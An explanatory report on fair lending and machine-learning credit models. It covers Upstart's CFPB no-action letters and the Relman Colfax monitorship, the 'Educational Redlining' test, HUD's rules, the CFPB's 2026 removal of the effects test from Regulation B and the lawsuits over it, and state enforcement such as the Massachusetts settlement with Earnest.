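Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning and alternative data, such as the applicant's education and work history, to approve and price personal loans. In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. The staff did not endorse the model described in Upstart's application, but they stated that they had no present intention of recommending action against the company over it under ECOA. In return, Upstart would report on its lending and on how it protected consumers.

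In August 2019 the CFPB reported in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* that Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 16 percent lower on average. Across groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex, approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent and rates fell by 15 to 17 percent. Applicants with credit scores of 620 to 660 were approved about twice as often. The fair lending tests showed no disparities that needed further analysis.

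Henry-Nickie cited these results as the findings of a CFPB audit, but Upstart had run the simulations itself and the CFPB had not replicated them. Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical one it had built without machine learning or alternative data. The test measured whether Upstart's model made disparities worse than the traditional one did, so it could miss a large gap that both models shared. For example, if the traditional model approved 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants, and Upstart's approved 75 and 50 percent, approvals would rise by a quarter for both groups, but the adverse impact ratio would still be 0.67. Henry-Nickie cautioned that the results did not prove the algorithm was free of bias.

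### The "Educational Redlining" report

A week before the hearing, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining* (2020), a black-box test of Upstart that used loan quotes from lenders' public websites. According to KPBS (2020), the group applied to Upstart dozens of times as the same fictional borrower, a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York earning $50,000, and changed only his university.

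WSHU (2020) reported that the loan was for $30,000 over five years. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, where most students were Latino, would have paid at least $1,724 more. The report also found that Wells Fargo charged community college students $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan, but that figure came from averaging the advertised rates of two separate products, so it reveals little about algorithms.

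The Upstart test is good evidence that the applicant's university affected the price, since nothing else in the application differed. It could not show whether Upstart charged Black borrowers more overall, or whether the university helped predict repayment. Upstart disputed the findings, and Foster put both the report and the company's response into the hearing record. The day after the hearing, five Democratic senators wrote to Upstart about its use of education data. In a review, Senator Warren's office objected that Upstart considered the average test scores of a university's incoming students, which tend to be lower at universities with high concentrations of minority students.

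### What the independent monitor found

Upstart received a second no-action letter on 30 November 2020. The next day it signed an agreement with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model. This resembled Foster's third-party audit, except that no law required it and Upstart agreed to it under pressure from critics. Relman Colfax published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

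The last of them, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes two sets of tests. In the first, the monitor looked for variables that acted as proxies for protected traits, and found none likely to do so for race, national origin or sex. Some variables could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but the monitor did not find that they were useful to the model mainly because of their link to age. The monitor tested variables one at a time, so these tests could not rule out proxies that the model created by combining several.

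The second set compared outcomes. The monitor counted a gap as meaningful if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter benchmark than four-fifths. Black applicants were approved at a significantly lower rate. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but these differences were too small to meet the monitor's threshold. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024) therefore goes too far in stating that the monitor found no pricing disparities.

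The approval gap does not contradict the results Upstart gave the CFPB, because those results compared two models, while the monitor compared Black applicants with white ones. The monitor also did not adjust for creditworthiness, as Relman Colfax explained in its second report, so the gap alone did not prove a violation. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

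Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping universities by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions, so that a university whose graduates earned 10 percent more than the average for those institutions would count the same as one whose graduates earned 10 percent more than the average for all other universities. But Upstart applied this adjustment only where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one racial group. Of the two universities in the original complaint, Howard had a student body that was 89 percent Black and New Mexico State one that was about 59 percent Latino, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* (2020). On those figures,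 the adjustment would have covered only Howard.

During the monitoring, Upstart also adopted the monitor's proxy tests and the 0.90 threshold, and improved the disparate impact testing it did before every model update. It developed a new method of searching for alternatives, which uses a second model to detect disparities and feed them back during training. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use this method for disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and to keep a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor did not validate the new method.

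Upstart's model changed faster than outside reviewers could assess it. In April 2022 the company told the CFPB, as its second no-action letter required, that it wanted to add a significant number of variables. The agency asked for more time to review them. Upstart preferred to give up the letter so that it could make the changes promptly, and the CFPB terminated it on 8 June 2022, well before its three-year term ended. The agency said it had never done the analysis needed to decide whether the model complied with ECOA, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). By September 2022 the outside monitor had identified an alternative model that would probably have been viable and reduced the gap for Black applicants, but Upstart had already replaced the model it was meant to improve on.

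### How much accuracy an alternative may lose

The monitor therefore recommended that, in future updates, Upstart adopt a less discriminatory model if that model's performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's performance. Upstart refused, and the two sides never agreed.

The dispute was partly statistical. In an invented example, the existing model has an accuracy score of 80, give or take 1, and an alternative scores 79.5. Under the monitor's rule, the alternative is acceptable because its score lies between 79 and 81. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the models directly. An unusual batch of borrowers tends to move both scores in the same direction, so the difference may be much more certain than either score. If it is 0.5, give or take 0.2, the alternative is clearly worse by Upstart's test.

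Upstart's method is the better way to learn which model is more accurate. But the legal test is whether the alternative would serve the lender's legitimate needs, and a loss of accuracy can be certain but too small to matter. The monitor's range can't be used to decide this either, because such ranges usually narrow as a lender collects more data, while the effect of losing half a point stays the same. Some lenders use a fixed limit instead. If they would tolerate a 5 percent decline in performance before rebuilding a model, they may accept the same decline in exchange for a smaller disparity. Upstart replied that its business depended on offering investors and partner banks the most accurate predictions possible.

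One of the monitor's findings weakens that reply. Upstart's model predicts both default and early repayment, because early repayment deprives investors of interest. An alternative model predicted default almost exactly as well as the original, so much of the argument was about predicting early repayment. Relman Colfax noted that the law is unsettled on which business interests count in lending, but thought a court would probably accept both avoiding defaults and avoiding early repayment. If a court accepted only the first, Upstart would have much less reason to reject such an alternative.

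The monitor also admitted that a court might side with Upstart and require equal accuracy. It warned that lenders would then "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative, because developers have already tuned the existing model to perform as well as possible. Upstart maintained that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor had not verified. Laufer and colleagues sometimes found ways to reduce disparities without losing accuracy, which gives Upstart some support. But a lender that insists on equal accuracy will reject any further reduction that makes the model even slightly less accurate.

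### What became a duty and what became practice

Congress has enacted none of the hearing's proposals for audits. On 7 May 2021, the task force held a second "Equitable Algorithms" hearing, about racial justice in housing and finance. Stephen Hayes, who led the Upstart monitoring, testified that rigorous testing can prevent discriminatory effects, according to Relman Colfax (2021). The bill closest to these ideas, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, predates both hearings and would require large companies to assess the effects of automated decisions in areas such as lending. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but it has not become law.

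Federal guidance on models has become weaker. On 17 April 2026 the three main banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on violations of law. It covers machine-learning credit models, including those bought from vendors, but excludes generative AI. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a profitable model that wrongly refuses creditworthy applicants might pose little risk by this definition. Henry-Nickie had wanted the CFPB to fill this gap. The agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

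The CFPB came closest to requiring lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives. In April 2023 Patrice Ficklin, who headed its fair lending office, called rigorous searches "a critical component of fair lending compliance management". In January 2025 the agency reported that its examiners had told credit card lenders to test their scoring models for disparate impact and look for such alternatives. In 2026 it removed the effects test from Regulation B, and with it the basis for that demand. Many lenders test anyway, as Black and colleagues found in interviews, but each decides for itself how hard to search and how much accuracy to give up.

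Some states have gone further. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would require companies using AI in lending decisions to guard against discrimination and assess their systems every year. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Massachusetts relied on its existing consumer protection and lending laws. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, after alleging that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had scored applicants partly by the average default rate at their university. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for fair lending risks.

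## Disparate impact law after the hearing

The witnesses assumed that a lender could be liable for a model's discriminatory effects even if nobody intended them. The Supreme Court had accepted this for mortgages in 2015, and Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), supported it for other loans. By 2026 the CFPB had rejected this reading of ECOA and HUD had proposed to repeal its housing rule, which left the matter largely to courts and states.

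### HUD's rules on housing

In its final rule, published in September 2020, HUD kept a version of the five elements it had proposed in 2019, so a plaintiff would still have had to allege at the outset that the challenged policy was arbitrary. HUD dropped the three defences for models but added one for any policy meant to predict an outcome, such as default. It reasoned that if a model were too strict with Black applicants, the ones it approved should default less often than approved white borrowers. A lender whose Black borrowers defaulted at least as often could therefore argue that its model was not too strict.

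The reasoning is unsound because averages among approved borrowers do not show where the cutoff is. Suppose a model overestimates Black applicants' risk, so that the lender accepts white applicants with a true default risk of up to 10 percent but Black applicants only up to 8 percent. If most of its white borrowers have a risk of about 3 percent and most of its Black borrowers about 6 percent, the Black borrowers will default more often even though the lender held them to a stricter standard.

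Unlike the 2019 proposal, the final rule let a plaintiff defeat this defence with a less discriminatory alternative that did not impose materially greater costs. The invented bank could have argued that its $14,000 loss from switching to Model B was material. If the bank earned enough on each repaid loan to gain from the switch, it could not have made this argument.

The rule never took effect. On 25 October 2020, the day before it was due to start, a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended it nationwide at the request of two housing groups. He thought the changes could severely weaken disparate impact liability and that HUD had probably not justified them. The 2013 rule stayed in force, and HUD formally restored it in March 2023. Borrowers challenging a mortgage model could therefore rely on the three-step test throughout this period, without having to overcome the new rule's special defence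 for predictions.

HUD changed course again on 14 January 2026, when it proposed to repeal the regulation. The repeal was still only a proposal in mid-2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Borrowers could still challenge mortgage models after a repeal, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* rests on the Fair Housing Act itself. But courts would have to work out from precedent who must prove what at each step, which HUD's regulation now spells out.

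### The CFPB's 2026 rule on credit

The wider change began with Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025. The order set a federal policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president cannot amend a statute but can tell agencies how to enforce it and which regulations to reconsider.

In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

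The old regulation stated that Congress "intended an 'effects test' concept" to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. The replacement says the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The official commentary used to explain that a neutral practice could be unlawful if another with less disparate impact would serve the lender's need as well. It now treats neutral criteria as unlawful only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait.

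The CFPB also changed the commentary on credit scoring. It deleted a warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could face a challenge under the effects test, and kept a statement that such systems generally treat applicants objectively. If the invented bank used Model A for credit cards, rejected Black applicants could no longer cite Regulation B when presenting Model B as a fairer alternative.

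Many opponents told the CFPB that disparate impact claims mattered most for automated models, where intent is especially hard to prove. The CFPB replied that the deliberate use of proxies would remain illegal, and that disparate impact liability might burden AI developers and discourage models that expand access to credit. It added that if ECOA does not cover unintended effects, Congress made that choice. This argument is sound only if the CFPB has read the statute correctly.

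### The argument over ECOA's wording

The CFPB begins its argument with the test in *Inclusive Communities*, under which a statute allows disparate impact claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's state of mind. The Fair Housing Act's section on sales and rentals meets this test with the words "otherwise make unavailable", but the CFPB finds no reference to consequences in ECOA's phrase "on the basis of".

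The best precedent for reading ECOA to exclude disparate impact claims is *Smith v. City of Jackson*, a 2005 case under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. One clause of that act forbids discrimination because of age, and the next forbids acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. The justices agreed that the first clause did not allow disparate impact claims, but most held that the second did. ECOA's central prohibition looks more like the first clause.

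Opponents reasonably replied that the Fair Housing Act's lending section also forbids discrimination "because of" a trait without any phrase about effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB answered that this section is accompanied by an exemption that lets property appraisers consider any factor except the protected traits. Appraisers would need that exemption only if neutral factors could make them liable. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, let lenders consider protected traits, such as age in a sound scoring system. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court said so little about the lending section that a judge could read the decision either way.

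Another dispute concerns ECOA's punitive damages clause, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was "intentional". Opponents inferred that some violations must be unintentional. The CFPB suggested that the word might refer to degrees of intent, including recklessness. A simpler explanation is that ECOA also imposes procedural duties, such as giving applicants a decision within thirty days, which a lender can break by accident. The clause therefore makes sense whether or not the Act covers disparate impact.

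The opponents' case is much stronger on legislative history. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments said courts and agencies could look at "the effects of a creditor's practices". It named *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, as a guide. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time, adopted the effects test in January 1977, and regulators kept it for nearly fifty years. Consumer groups also pointed out that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination.

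Some supporters of the new rule objected that the Senate report came two years after Congress wrote the original prohibition. That objection is weak for race, which Congress added only in 1976, when, by the CFPB's own account, it re-enacted the whole statute. The CFPB mainly answered that committee reports cannot add what the text lacks, and that the Supreme Court has never found disparate impact liability based on legislative history alone.

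The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a judge interprets statutes. A judge who gives the text priority has good reason to side with the CFPB, while one who looks to what Congress meant in 1976 has better reason to side with its opponents. The Supreme Court has become less favourable to the opponents since *Inclusive Communities*, as three of the five justices in that majority, Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer, have left.

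### Whether courts must follow the CFPB

Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must find the best reading of an unclear statute themselves rather than defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation. The CFPB relies on the Court's statement that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it. A consumer group replied that under *Loper Bright* an agency's interpretation deserves great weight if it dates from around the time of enactment. The Board's 1977 interpretation fits that description much better than the CFPB's 2026 interpretation.

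Appeals court decisions mostly favour the opponents' view but contain little analysis. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits found that ECOA allows disparate impact claims, though the Supreme Court later vacated the Fifth Circuit's judgment on other grounds. The Sixth and D.C. Circuits assumed that ECOA allows such claims without deciding the question. The CFPB discounts the Fifth and Ninth Circuit decisions because neither examined the statute's wording.

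A borrower can still sue over a credit card model's effects, but would have to persuade the court that the CFPB is wrong. Even then, the lender might not have to pay, because ECOA protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule or interpretation in good faith, including one that a court later strikes down. A lender that stopped looking for less discriminatory models after July 2026 could try to use this protection, although a borrower might answer that the rule did not require lenders to stop looking.

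Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in federal court in Washington in May 2026. Its lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart. According to NCLC, the Alliance argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the 32-day comment period was too short, that the cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

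The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). NCLC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund represent them, so NCLC's criticism of the rule comes from one side of the dispute. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that the first case was still under way then.

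A victory for the plaintiffs might not settle whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. If a court struck the rule down because the comment period was too short, the old wording of Regulation B would return, but the CFPB could begin a new rulemaking and other courts would still have to interpret the statute. Congress could resolve the question by amending ECOA to expressly allow or forbid such claims.

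### What still binds a lender that uses machine learning

ECOA still forbids disparate treatment, including deliberately using a neutral variable as a proxy for a protected characteristic. But the proxies that worried the witnesses usually arise in training because they predict default, and the lender may not know about them. If the lender later discovers such a proxy and keeps the model, an applicant would still struggle to prove intent, since courts generally distinguish choosing a policy because of its effect on a group from choosing it despite that effect.

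Statistics remain relevant to disparate treatment cases. Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that a statistical imbalance alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but it declined and left the question to the courts.

The new commentary also creates a risk for lenders that try to reduce disparities, because it covers proxies intended to advantage a group as well as those intended to harm one. Suppose the hypothetical bank replaces one variable with another because the change raises approvals of Black applicants. A rejected white applicant might argue that the new variable is a deliberate proxy for race. The bank could reply that it applies the same formula to everyone and that the variable predicts repayment. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB did not forbid the practice, but it declined to give that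 confirmation because it considered such guidance too detailed for a regulation.

Creditors must also still give reasons when they refuse any kind of credit. These reasons help an applicant correct a mistake, but they reveal little about discrimination. An applicant who learns that her short credit history counted against her cannot tell from the notice whether the model refuses creditworthy Black applicants more often than white ones. Finding that out requires comparing many decisions.

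The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured by a home. Federal policy now distinguishes these loans from other credit, a distinction that was legally uncertain in 2020. Federal agencies are also unlikely to bring disparate impact cases. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, stopped pursuing disparate impact in August 2026. This leaves the cases to private plaintiffs, who usually lack an examiner's access to the lender's model and data.

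### State law

State law has become the main alternative for credit cards, car loans and student loans. Every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, though not all clearly cover disparate impact. State courts need not follow the CFPB's reading of ECOA when interpreting their own state's law. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law, and Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in 2026.

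The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest shows how a state can act on an underwriting model. The attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that Earnest's use of universities' default rates had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms. This was much like the complaint against Upstart. She also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, and alleged that some refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons.

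Earnest agreed to test its models, maintain written policies for them, and report regularly to the attorney general. These terms resemble the audits discussed at the hearing, but they bind only Earnest. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether its model broke the law or how much accuracy the company would have had to give up for a fairer model.

Other states intend to keep enforcing their laws. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen attorneys general issued guidance to that effect on 17 September 2026, covering lending, housing and employment.

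Lenders have begun to resist state disparate impact rules. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The argument is weaker for mortgages than it would be for credit cards, because the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims. But if the court accepted it, lenders could use the same reasoning against other states' rules.
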